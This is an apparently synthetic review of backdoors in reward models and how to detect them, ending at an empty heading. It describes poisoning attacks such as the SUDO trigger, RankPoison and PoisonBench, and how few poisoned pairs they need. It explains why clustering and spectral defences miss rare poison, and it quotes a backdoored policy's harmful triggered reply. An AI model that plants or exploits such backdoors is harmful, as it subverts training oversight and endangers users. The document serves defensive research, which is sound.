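# Finding backdoors in reward models: feature analysis compared with trigger search and activation clustering

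## Reward models, backdoors and what detection means

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number, a score for how much a person would like that answer. Some papers call it a preference model. Companies use these scores to train chatbots, which learn to write whatever the reward model scores highly. A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that someone has planted in a model to appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger may be a word, a phrase, a writing style or, for models that process images, a visual pattern. In a reward model, the planted behaviour is a reversed judgement. For example, the model normally scores a polite refusal above instructions for burglary, but scores the instructions higher when the prompt contains the trigger word.

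Suppose a team wants to know whether such a word exists for its reward model. The team may have downloaded the model from a public repository without knowing it was poisoned. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), which studies small input changes that flip a reward model's preference, treats this as a practical threat. Or the team may have trained the model itself on comparisons it paid people to make, and one of those annotators may have been an attacker. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies this second case. In both cases, the model passes the team's ordinary tests, and the team has to decide what else to check.

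### From preferences to scores

A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, one labelled as chosen and one as rejected. Typically a language model writes both answers and a person picks the better one. Developers build the reward model from an existing language model by replacing the output layer, which predicts the next word, with one that gives a single number (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025, *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*). The layers below it are still those of a language model, so many tools for inspecting language models also work on reward models.

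Training rests on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It turns two scores into a probability:

P(chosen preferred) = sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give 0.5. If the chosen answer scores two points higher the probability is 0.88, and if it scores two points lower it is 0.12. Training adjusts the network to make the average of the following loss over all pairs as small as possible:

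loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.13 for a lead of two points, 0.69 for a tie and 2.13 for a deficit of two points. A pair that the model ranks the wrong way round therefore has a large effect on its weights during training. The formula treats every label as correct, so a deliberately mislabelled pair has as large an effect as an honestly labelled one.

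A reward model's training loss depends only on the difference between the scores it gives two answers to the same prompt. A single score is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor, however strange it looks, because a trigger that raised the scores of all answers to a prompt by the same amount would leave every preference intact. It is more informative to compare the gap between two answers' scores with and without the suspected trigger.

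Once the reward model is ready, developers use it to train the policy, the language model that users will talk to. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them without further human labelling, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (often proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward model scores harmful answers higher than harmless ones whenever a certain word appears, training pushes the policy towards giving harmful answers when that word is present.

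### The vocabulary of an attack

Rando and Tramèr write the attacker's aim as a pair of inequalities. For a prompt p:

r(p, chosen) > r(p, rejected)

r(p + trigger, chosen) < r(p + trigger, rejected)

Ordinary evaluation misses the attack because, as the first line shows, the model performs as well as before on prompts without the trigger. Most of the backdoor literature concerns classifiers, for which the definition is slightly different. In its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes a backdoor as something that makes a model misclassify any sample containing the trigger, usually into a class the attacker chooses. A reward model has no classes, and the attacker instead reverses an ordering of responses. A detection method that tests each possible target class in turn therefore needs some adaptation before it can be used on reward models.

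An attack has a poisoning rate, which is the share of training examples the attacker altered, and an attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. Rando and Tramèr's best-known model, for instance, had a poisoning rate of 10% and the trigger SUDO. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* later found that adding SUDO reversed the model's ranking of 92.5% of the harmlessness pairs it had ranked correctly without the trigger.

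The restriction to pairs that the model first gets right matters because reward models often disagree with their human labels. An unpoisoned baseline that Rando and Tramèr trained reached 73% accuracy on clean test pairs, so it disagreed with the label on about one pair in four. A single wrong judgement therefore does not show that an attacker poisoned the model.

Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) met the same difficulty on a much larger scale in TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoored models. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, they identify ordinary misclassification and adversarial examples as major sources of false alarms. An adversarial example is an input that someone has optimised, after training, to fool a model that nobody has tampered with, and from the outside it can look exactly like a trigger.

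### Three different tasks

Most detectors output a suspicion score and let the user choose the cut-off. The usual measure of their quality is AUC, the chance that the detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. TrojAI first used cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes severely. Reese and colleagues report that teams spent much effort adjusting and clipping their probabilities to avoid the penalty, and that the programme eventually switched to AUC because it measures how well a detector separates clean models from trojaned ones.

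AUC doesn't account for how rare the positive cases are. About half of TrojAI's models carried a trojan. If instead only ten of the 1,000 reward models in a repository had a backdoor, a detector that caught 90% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones would raise 108 alarms, 99 of them false.

What counts as a "positive case" also depends on the task. Papers use "detection" for at least three different tasks, and a method's AUC on one doesn't show how well it does on the others.

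In one form of detection, the detector receives a whole model and decides whether it is poisoned. This is what the team with the downloaded file wants, but in theory it can be impossible. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 result by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, who showed that, for some kinds of model and under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient procedure can detect, even with full access to the weights. However, this attack requires tampering with the training process itself, which an annotator who fills in preference labels cannot do.

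Detection can mean **flagging the inputs or training rows that carry a trigger**. The detector receives one example at a time and decides whether it triggers the backdoor. Christiano and colleagues study this version as a game in which the defender sees either an honest function with a random input or a backdoored function with its trigger, and must say which. They chose it partly because of the impossibility result for whole models. But under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can win this game against arbitrary circuits of moderate size.

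Results look much better in experiments on simple triggers. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports AUCs above 0.94 for several methods on a language model that had thoroughly learned to print a hostile sentence whenever the prompt contained a deployment marker. But these AUCs measure how well the methods rank inputs to a model that the experimenters had backdoored themselves, not how well they would tell a backdoored model from a clean one.

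For a reward model, the examples could be preference pairs in the training set or prompts that arrive later, during policy training. Poisoned pairs are already in the dataset and can be inspected, but a detector that monitors live prompts can't find anything until a prompt containing the trigger arrives.

**Recovering the trigger** means identifying exactly what activates the backdoor. If the trigger is a single fixed word, the detector must name that word. Other triggers are rules, such as a sentence structure or a style, and an attacker who knows the rule can write new triggers faster than a defender can block old ones. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) distinguishes recovering the full rule from three other tasks: noticing that a backdoor exists, eliciting one working trigger, and removing the behaviour without identifying its cause.

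Kaneko also proves that if an attacker plants a rule purely through the labels of poisoned data, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover it. The original training run learned the rule from examples, so the defender can repeat the run and learn it too. A backdoor of this kind therefore cannot have the one-way security of a cryptographic key. In theory, the argument extends to poisoned preference pairs, though Kaneko's experiments used instruction-tuned language models, not reward models. However, the defender needs correctly labelled examples with and without the trigger, and a defender who had those would already be close to finding the rule.

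The three jobs are connected. A team that recovers a trigger can insert it into fresh prompts, check whether the model's preferences flip, and search its data for more instances. But a detection method may flag a model as suspect without identifying the trigger. A string that reliably reverses a reward model's judgement could also be a natural trojan, a trigger-like weakness that the model learned from ordinary data with no attacker involved, though it would still be worth fixing.

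### What the defender holds

How hard any of this is depends on what the defender has to work with, and papers differ a great deal on the point.

If an annotator is the suspect, the training data is the most useful thing to have because it contains the poisoned pairs. A team that trained its own reward model has this data, but it is usually unavailable for a downloaded model. TrojAI deliberately took the position of a team with a downloaded model. Reese and colleagues explain that many organisations get finished models from third parties and can see little or nothing of how the supplier trained them.

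A defender who downloads a reward model has its weights, and so can run the model, record its activations (the vectors of numbers that each layer produces) and compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the score. A customer who uses a reward model through a paid interface sees only the scores, and can look for a backdoor only by trying different inputs.

Backdoors are considerably easier to detect with a clean reference model, meaning one of the same origin that is known to have no backdoor. TrojAI's organisers found that when they fine-tuned trojaned models from a single public source, detectors could look for anything odd in the change from that source, so they trained models from scratch where they could. In practice, the reference may not exist. *MBTSAD* (2025), a method for removing backdoors from language models, assumes that the defender has a small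 set of clean examples but may lack the original clean weights, for instance because the model has been pruned or distilled into a smaller one. For reward models, the public language model underneath is often available, but it has had no preference training, so comparing the two would probably show the changes from legitimate preference training along with whatever the attacker added.

The last item is examples that contain the trigger, which a great many published detectors need. Kaneko notes that in practice these examples come from red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) or from analyzing an incident, and that having the weights does not by itself provide them.

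### Known and unknown triggers

In a typical experiment, researchers take a model with a known backdoor, prepare inputs with and without the trigger, train a classifier on some of them and test it on the rest. A high score shows that the trigger leaves a detectable trace inside the model. But the classifier was trained on examples of that same trigger, so the score doesn't show whether it would detect a different trigger word, which may leave a different trace.

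The backdoor check in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* tests one candidate trigger at a time. It inserts the trigger just before the assistant's turn and compares the scores of two answers with and without it. If the trigger doesn't change which answer scores higher, the conclusion is "model not backdoored for this trigger". The team with the downloaded model would have to repeat this for every candidate. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) notes in its worked example that finding the phrase by testing would mean guessing it. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads), trying every single token is tedious but possible. But there are about a billion two-token phrases, and no list of phrases would include a trigger that consists of a writing style.

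A test with an unknown trigger has to keep the trigger hidden from whoever builds the detector, and it should include clean models so that false alarms count. Even then, a good result can be fragile. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) tested detectors that did well on a standard benchmark, varying only how intensively the attacker had trained the backdoor, and found that they were not robust to the change. The experiments covered a single language model with misclassification as the attacker's goal, so they do not establish how well detection would work on a reward model. They do suggest that a benchmark score may not hold for attacks outside the benchmark.

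There are three families of methods for detecting backdoors in reward models. Activation clustering groups the training examples by the activations they produce, in the hope that the poisoned examples form a separate group. Trigger inversion starts from the trained model and searches for an input pattern that produces the planted behaviour. Feature analysis, the newest of the three, splits the model's activations into many learned directions, each ideally representing one recognisable concept, and looks for directions that respond to the trigger.

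None of the three methods was originally developed for reward models. NIST notes that most defences against backdoors were designed for image classifiers and for triggers with a fixed pattern. *SAFER* (2025), a study of safety-related features in reward models, observes that most work on poisoned preference data demonstrates the vulnerability but does not systematically explore detection or repair.

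## How poisoned preference data changes a reward model

Most of the direct evidence on backdoored reward models comes from one family, which Rando and Tramèr trained in 2023 and released as a benchmark. They started from the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions (7B and 13B) of LLaMA-2, an open language model from Meta. The preference pairs came from the harmlessness part of a public Anthropic dataset, where the label normally favours the less harmful answer. In some of the pairs, they added SUDO to the end of the prompt and swapped the labels, so that the more harmful answer became the chosen one. They left the other pairs unchanged and trained as usual.

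The table gives their results as accuracy, meaning the share of test pairs in which the model scores the originally chosen answer higher.

| Poisoning rate | 7B, no trigger | 7B, with SUDO | 13B, no trigger | 13B, with SUDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
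| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

The trigger word SUDO has no effect on a clean model, so the damage comes from the poisoned pairs and not from the word being unusual. Accuracy on pairs without the trigger doesn't reveal the poisoning, since every poisoned 7B model scored slightly higher on them than the clean one did.

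The attack worked with very little poisoned data. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, counted 42,537 pairs in the same data, so a poisoning rate of 0.5% is about 213 pairs. Rando and Tramèr also trained 7B reward models with other secret strings in place of SUDO. They describe the results as log-linear, with accuracy on triggered prompts falling roughly linearly with the logarithm of the poisoning rate. The attack therefore doesn't depend on the word SUDO.

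### Reversal and confusion

Suppose a prompt asks for help with a burglary, and a reward model gives a refusal 2.0 and a set of instructions 0.5. The gap is 1.5, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns it into a probability of 0.82 that the refusal is the preferred answer. With the trigger in the prompt, the same two answers get −1.0 and 1.2. The gap is now −2.2 and the probability is 0.10. (The scores are invented, but the arithmetic is the model's own.)

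The training loss explains why so few pairs can do this. Early in training, the model has not yet learned anything about SUDO, so it gives the poisoned version of this pair the same scores, 2.0 and 0.5. But the label now marks the instructions as chosen, so the loss is 1.70 instead of 0.20. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the score gap is one minus the probability the model gives to the labelled winner. That is 0.82 for the poisoned pair and 0.18 for the honest one, so the poisoned pair's gradient is more than four times as large. Lowering the scores of all refusals would not help, because the model would then misrank thousands of honest pairs. A model that reverses its ranking only when SUDO is present has a low loss on both poisoned and honest pairs.

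To score well below 50% on triggered pairs, a model must still be able to tell the harmful answer from the harmless one, and then rank them the wrong way round. If the trigger merely confused the model, its scores would carry no information about which answer was better, and accuracy would be 50%. A model that agrees with the label on 74.1% of ordinary pairs would agree on 25.9% of triggered ones if the trigger reversed every ranking. The 7B model with 10% poison reached 27.2%, so the reversal was nearly complete.

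The figures at low poisoning rates are harder to interpret. If the trigger reverses a random share of rankings, 42.5% accuracy means it reverses about two thirds of them, and 27.2% means about 97%. But the reversals at 0.5% poisoning may well not be random. They could be concentrated in pairs whose scores were already close, and average accuracy can't distinguish the two cases. A defender who tries the right trigger on only a few prompts might therefore see no effect.

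### How it differs from a backdoor in a classifier

In the standard attack on an image classifier, a small pattern sends every image that contains it to one class. A network can do that crudely, by adding a large constant to the output for the target class whatever else is in the picture. The same trick fails on a reward model, which has only one output. Both answers share the prompt that holds the trigger, so a constant added to the score would leave every preference intact. To reverse a preference, the change in score has to depend on the answer. For any answer y and some constant c, the simplest way is a change of sign:

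r(p + trigger, y) = c − k · r(p, y), with k > 0

The gap between two answers is then −k times what it was. In the burglary example k is about 1.5.

So the network has to combine two pieces of information: whether the trigger is present and how harmful the answer is. A detector that finds some part of the network responding to SUDO has found at most half of this mechanism. A clean model may well respond to an unusual word too, without any effect on its ranking. The backdoor test in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* leaves both answers unchanged, while the paper's other input changes, paraphrases and stock phrases added to the answers, are visible in the text of the answers.

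A reward model also has no target class, so the defender can't work through a list of classes and has to guess which judgement the attacker reversed. Harmlessness is only one candidate. The training data is less helpful too. Poisoned images often share the attacker's label, which lets a defender look for an odd group within one class, but no such label groups poisoned preference pairs, because every pair in the file has one chosen and one rejected answer.

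A defender has to compare two answers to the same prompt to notice a reversed judgement in a reward model, whereas a triggered image with the wrong label is visibly wrong on its own.

### From the reward model to the policy

Corrupting the reward model was much easier than corrupting the chatbot trained on it. Rando and Tramèr used their poisoned 7B reward models to train policies with PPO, then measured how harmful the policies' answers were on 224 test prompts. For both 7B and 13B policies, the backdoor appeared only once the poisoning rate reached 5%, and it was stronger at 10%. At 4%, the 7B reward model already had a triggered accuracy of 30%, but the policy trained on it stayed largely safe.

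Above the threshold, the trigger clearly changes the policy's responses. One test prompt was about whether it would be best to run over a person who was standing in front of the car and wouldn't move. The 13B policy at 5% poisoning responded with a request to repeat the question. With SUDO added to the prompt, its response was yes, that was the only way to get them out of the way. Policies like this one were later the targets of a 2024 trigger-finding competition.

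Rando and Tramèr suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback tolerates poisoned data because it already has to handle disagreement among annotators. The number of triggered prompts during policy training probably matters too. They used the same prompts to train the reward model and the policy, so at a poisoning rate of 4%, only about one policy prompt in 25 contained SUDO, and the reversed scores could influence the policy only on those prompts. Two of their experiments are consistent with this. A second pass of PPO over the data made the attack work at 3%, though less well than one pass at 5%. Poisoning only conversations about murder also worked at 3%, with limited spread to other harmful topics.

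If a developer trained the policy on new prompts without the trigger, the backdoor in the reward model would not activate, but it would still be there for the next training run. Finding no backdoor in the policy is therefore weak evidence that the reward model has none, and a team that wants to know has to inspect the reward model itself.

### Longer answers to "How" questions

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, argued that the SUDO attack was unrealistic because annotators can usually rank answers but not edit prompts, and because a strange word in the data is easy to notice. Their attack, RankPoison, only swaps labels, and its trigger is an ordinary question beginning with "How". The planted behaviour is a preference for longer answers, which cost more when a company charges by the token. They poisoned 5% of a public safety dataset of about 330,000 pairs and trained a reward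 model from LLaMA-7B.

On "How" questions, the clean reward model scored the longer answer higher in 33% of test pairs, and the poisoned model did so in 65%. On other questions, the rate barely changed, from 43.6% to 44.3%. Harmlessness accuracy on "How" questions fell from 71% to 60%, still well above the 50% expected by chance, so the trigger reversed the model's preference on length but not on harmlessness. A defender who tested "How" and looked for reversed harmlessness rankings would have seen only a somewhat less accurate model, and might well have gone on to test other triggers.

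The policy trained with PPO on the poisoned reward model gave longer answers than the clean policy to 70% of "How" prompts and 54% of other prompts. On the other prompts, the share of harmful answers rose from 8.5% to 14.3%, even though the reward model's harmlessness accuracy there was intact. A backdoor that is quite precise in the reward model can evidently still affect the policy's answers to prompts without the trigger.

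### Attacks without a separate reward model

Much of the later work does not use a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs and treats the policy's own probabilities as an implicit reward. DPO results show what poisoned preferences can do to a policy, but they may not hold for a network that outputs a score.

The broadest of these studies is a benchmark by Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, which covers 22 language models. In one of its attacks, a triggered policy mentions a particular name, such as Tesla, more often than it should. Fu and colleagues varied the poisoning rate r between 0.01% and 5% and found that the logarithm of the name's frequency f rose in a straight line. For Llama-3-8B and "Tesla" the fit was

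log f = 143.37r − 7.41

The equation contradicts their conclusion that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model substantially. With natural logarithms, it gives a frequency of 0.25% at a poisoning rate of 1%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%, so nearly all of the increase comes between 3% and 5%. The relationship also can't hold at every poisoning rate, because for the same model and the name "Trump", the fit gives a frequency above 100% at a rate of 3%. In Rando and Tramèr's reward models, by contrast, the first 0.5% of poisoning does more than half of the damage. Both papers call their relationship log-linear, but the first takes the logarithm of the effect, while Rando and Tramèr take the logarithm of the poisoning rate.

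Fu and colleagues also found that an attack's success depends heavily on the trigger. The Tesla attack on Llama-3-8B had a success score of about 6 out of 100 with the innocuous phrase "What do you think?" and 97 with "SUDO". Words that don't fit their surroundings made the best triggers, but they are also the easiest for defenders to notice. In separate tests, the behaviour also appeared with triggers that weren't in the poisoned data.

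Pathmanathan and colleagues attacked DPO training of three 7B models on Rando and Tramèr's data. Poisoning the 0.5% of pairs with the most influence on training was roughly as effective as poisoning 4–5% at random. For Llama 2 after five passes over the data, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the triggered answers at 3.4 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.4 and 2.9 for random poisoning at 4% and 5%. On a second measure, based on a clean reward model, the targeted attack scored lower than random poisoning (2.5, compared with 3.0 and 4.3). An outside annotator would also struggle to carry out the targeted attack, because choosing the pairs required a model already trained on the clean data, and the influential pairs for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for the other two models.

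The gap between ranking answers and writing them also appears in DPO. In an experiment in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the training pairs favoured answers with a negative stance towards AI. After training, two models assigned the poisoned answer a higher probability than the alternative on nearly all of the poisoned training pairs, but the attack success rate on new prompts was only 30% for one model and 7% for the other. Models evidently learn to prefer an offered answer more easily than they learn to produce it, which fits the gap between 0.5% and 5% in Rando and Tramèr's results.

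Some developers now train models on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics or code, so they need no reward model for that stage. An attacker can still plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, added 200 poisoned examples to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 without changing the checking program. Across five models, the share of harmful answers to triggered prompts rose from 9–25% to 60–76%, while safety without the trigger stayed about the same. With no reward model to inspect, a defender has to examine the policy or the data.

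### How little poison is enough

*GREAT* (2025), a study of backdoors triggered by emotional tones, summarizes earlier attacks on human feedback as needing to corrupt 1–5% of the data. Research on other kinds of training suggests that a dataset's size may not protect it, even though 1% of a large dataset is a lot to corrupt.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every size, 250 poisoned documents, but not 100, were enough to make the model write gibberish after a trigger. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Souly and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when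 the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

It is unclear whether reward models behave the same way. Souly and colleagues point out that earlier studies of preference poisoning never varied the mix of clean and poisoned data, and often reported only a percentage. Rando and Tramèr's dataset had a fixed size, so the rate and the number of poisoned pairs always rose together, and their table can't show which one determined whether the attack worked. If it was the number, the same 213 pairs would be enough in a dataset as large as RankPoison's, where they would be 0.06% of the data.

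Rando and Tramèr lean towards the view that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned examples. Two passes over data with 3% poison exposed the policy to more poisoned prompts than one pass at 5%, but produced a weaker backdoor. However, the second pass only repeated prompts that the policy had already seen, and the experiment concerned PPO, so it is weak evidence about how a reward model would respond to 213 new poisoned pairs among 330,000.

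Either way, a defender with the training data has to find a few poisoned labels among many that are merely doubtful. A clean 7B model disagrees with the label on about 27% of test pairs. If the training pairs are similar, it would disagree with over 11,000 of them, while perhaps 213 pairs are poisoned. Searching for harmful content doesn't help, because a harmlessness dataset is supposed to contain it. Wang and colleagues tested a filter against a version of RankPoison without a trigger, discarding the 5% of training pairs with the highest loss and then retraining. The policy still wrote longer answers than the clean one 65% of the time, down from 73% before filtering, and its share of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12%.

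## Finding poisoned examples by clustering activations

The loss filter that Wang and colleagues tried removes the training pairs that the model fits worst. A backdoored model fits its poisoned pairs well, so the filter can easily remove the wrong ones. Activation clustering instead searches for examples whose activations differ from those of other examples with the same label, since two examples can lead to the same output for different reasons. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger but does need the training data, including the poisoned examples, so a team that has only downloaded a reward model cannot use the method.

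### Two clusters in every class

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, developed the method for classifiers. One of their examples is a stop sign with a sticker on it, which the attacker has labelled as a speed limit. The poisoned network classifies it as a speed limit, as it does a real speed-limit sign. But the real sign activates what the network has learned about speed limits, while the altered one activates what it has learned about stop signs, plus the sticker. The procedure has five steps:

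1. Train the classifier on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activation of the last hidden layer.
3. Sort the activations by class.
4. Compress each activation to ten numbers with independent component analysis, because distances become uninformative in spaces with very many dimensions.
5. Divide each class in two with k-means, which repeatedly assigns every point to the nearer of two centres and then moves each centre to the average of its points.

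K-means returns two clusters whether or not there is any poison, so the defender has to judge whether the split is suspicious. One clue is the relative size of the clusters. When 15% of a class was poisoned, the split was usually 85/15, while clean classes split somewhere between 50/50 and 70/30. Another clue is the silhouette score, which is high when the two clusters are well separated. For each point, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b its average distance to the other cluster. The score is the average of (b − a) / max(a, b) over all points. Chen and colleagues suggested a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, but their scores for poisoned classes (0.09 to 0.33) and clean classes (0.07 to 0.11) overlap.

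A slower check worked better. It involved retraining the model without the suspect cluster, then using the new model to classify the examples left out. The new model gave most clean examples the label they already had, and most poisoned examples the label of the class they originally came from.

Detection was close to perfect. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the trigger was a small pattern in the corner and 10% of the data was poisoned. Clustering the activations sorted 99.97% of the images correctly into poisoned and clean, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. It made no mistakes on traffic signs or on a set of film reviews. In the reviews, Chen and colleagues had added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative. The smaller cluster contained 479 reviews, and its most typical words were "good", "fun" and the signature, so inspecting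 it would reveal the trigger as well as the poisoned examples.

### The direction of greatest variance

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked for a single direction instead of two clusters. For each class, they subtract the average activation from every activation and find the direction v along which the results vary most (the top singular vector). Each example then gets an outlier score:

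score = ((activation − class average) · v)²

The defender removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains from scratch. The number removed depends on the defender's guess about how much of a class is poisoned. If the defender believes that at most 5% of a class is poisoned, the method removes 7.5% of every class, including classes with no poisoned examples.

Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with triggers as small as one pixel. In nine of the sixteen runs in their main table, a single pass removed every poisoned image. In the worst run, 57 of the 250 poisoned images remained, but retraining cut the attack success rate from 74% to 2%. The method also worked when they merged cats and dogs into one class to make the clean images more varied. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) remained concerned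 that Tran and colleagues had not tested whether unusual but harmless examples would mislead the algorithm.

### Why rare poison disappears

The reviewer's concern becomes serious when there is little poison. Suppose the clean activations have variance s² along some direction, and the trigger shifts the poisoned ones by a distance D along it. If the poisoned examples are a share e of the total, the variance along that direction is

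s² + e(1 − e)D²

The same e(1 − e) term appears in Tran and colleagues' proof. If s = 1 and D = 10, the poisoned examples are ten standard deviations away from the clean ones, and the variance along the trigger's direction is 1 + 0.0475 × 100 = 5.75 at e = 5% and 1.50 at e = 0.5%. Now suppose that the activations also vary along an ordinary direction, such as the length of the answer, with variance 3. The method selects the direction with the greatest variance, so it finds the trigger at 5% but answer length at 0.5%, with the break-even point just above 2%.

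In a preference dataset the size of Rando and Tramèr's (42,537 pairs), the method would remove about 319 pairs at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. If the chosen direction had nothing to do with the trigger, only one or two of the removed pairs would be poisoned, and more than 200 poisoned pairs would remain.

The poisoned examples in this calculation would form a separate group, with almost no overlap with the clean ones, if plotted along the right direction. A classifier trained on examples with the trigger would find that direction easily. Without such examples, the defender can inspect the top ten or hundred directions instead of one, but this produces more false alarms.

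Tran and colleagues prove that their method works if D² is at least 6s²/e. With s = 1, this condition requires a shift of 11 standard deviations at a poisoning rate of 5%, and 35 at 0.5%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, as the example with D = 10 shows. Still, it shows how quickly the required shift grows as poison gets rarer.

K-means has much the same weakness. It looks for the split that most reduces the average squared distance between points and the centre of their cluster. If the activations are not rescaled, separating the 0.5% of examples that are poisoned reduces that average by 0.5. Splitting the examples in half along the answer-length direction reduces it by about 1.9 (assuming a bell-shaped distribution), so the two clusters would be long answers and short answers.

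The early experiments avoided this problem by sorting examples by class. The 250 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 were 0.5% of the 50,000 training images, but they all had the same label, so they were 5% of the images in that class. The early attacks also needed a lot of poison. Chen and colleagues could not plant their traffic-sign backdoor with 10% or less of the target class poisoned. Later attacks need less. On models of program code, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) found that every attack configuration reached a 100% success rate, even at a poisoning rate of 1%. For reward models, Rando and Tramèr's results put the dangerous range at 0.5% or lower.

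### Later tests on images

Detection has also failed at higher poisoning rates. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (2026) tested both methods on CIFAR-10 with 10% poison. In the same setting, Tran and colleagues' main experiments had removed all but at most seven of 500 poisoned images. In the 2026 test, activation clustering caught none of the poisoned images, and the spectral method had an AUC of 0.545, barely better than guessing. The paper links the clustering failure to a fixed size limit for suspicious clusters but does not explain the spectral failure. A filter that finds nothing suspicious is therefore only weak evidence that the data are clean.

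*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points to subtle triggers as another difficulty, since the activations of poisoned and clean CIFAR-10 images are hard to separate when the trigger is a single pixel. Tran and colleagues also used one-pixel triggers on CIFAR-10, so success probably depends on details of the attack and the training.

Activation clustering also misses natural trojans. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) mixed clean images with images containing triggers that arose from ordinary training, then compared the silhouette scores of these mixed sets with those of purely clean sets. The scores overlapped, and many of the clean sets looked more suspicious than the mixed ones.

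Both 2018 methods were designed for poisoned examples with the wrong label. A stop sign labelled as a speed limit stands out among speed limits because the model still partly recognises it as a stop sign. That contrast disappears if the attacker poisons a class with images that belong to it. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes such an attack and tests it against spectral signatures. The target class had 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The defence was given the target class and could flag 135 images. It found none of the poisoned images for most pairs of classes, and almost half in its best case.

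Some defences for language models also perform differently depending on whether the poisoned examples are labelled correctly. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent defences on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though activation clustering was not among them. Two of the defences cut the attack success rate to about 16% when the labels were wrong, but left it around 90% when they were correct. A third showed the opposite pattern, with a rate of 92% for wrong labels and 31% for correct ones.

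### Filters for language-model training data

A generative language model has no classes to group its training examples by, so recent methods for cleaning its data group them in other ways. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) clusters the responses by their wording, giving more weight to distinctive words. This works because a backdoor usually makes the model produce a particular kind of output, so the poisoned responses resemble each other while clean ones are scattered. Rando and Tramèr's attack, however, adds no unusual responses, because the attacker only swaps the labels of existing answers.

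Other methods use gradients, which describe how each example would change the model's weights. *GradSentry* (2026) names GraCeFul, which clusters these gradients, as the state of the art. It also criticises existing filters for comparing examples with each other, which makes them dependent on the amount of data and vulnerable when poisoned examples are greatly outnumbered. The variance calculation has the same difficulty. *GradSentry* avoids it by scoring each example separately. It measures how evenly the strength of the output layer's gradient matrix is spread over its singular values, and discards examples where the spread is unusually even.

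This method would not transfer directly to a reward model. A language model's output layer has a row of weights for every token in the vocabulary, but a reward model's has only one row. A matrix with one row has only one singular value, so every example would get the same result. The defender would have to compute the gradient at some other layer, and it is unclear whether poisoned pairs would still stand out there.

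The language-model test closest to one on a poisoned reward model is a case study in *Watch the Weights* (2025), which illustrates the difficulties of detecting backdoors from activations. It examines a policy whose makers poisoned it during training from human feedback, so that it refuses harmful requests unless the trigger is present. The test used 313 harmful requests, each matched with a harmless request of similar structure, so the prompts were tidier than real data would be.

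### Preference pairs have no classes

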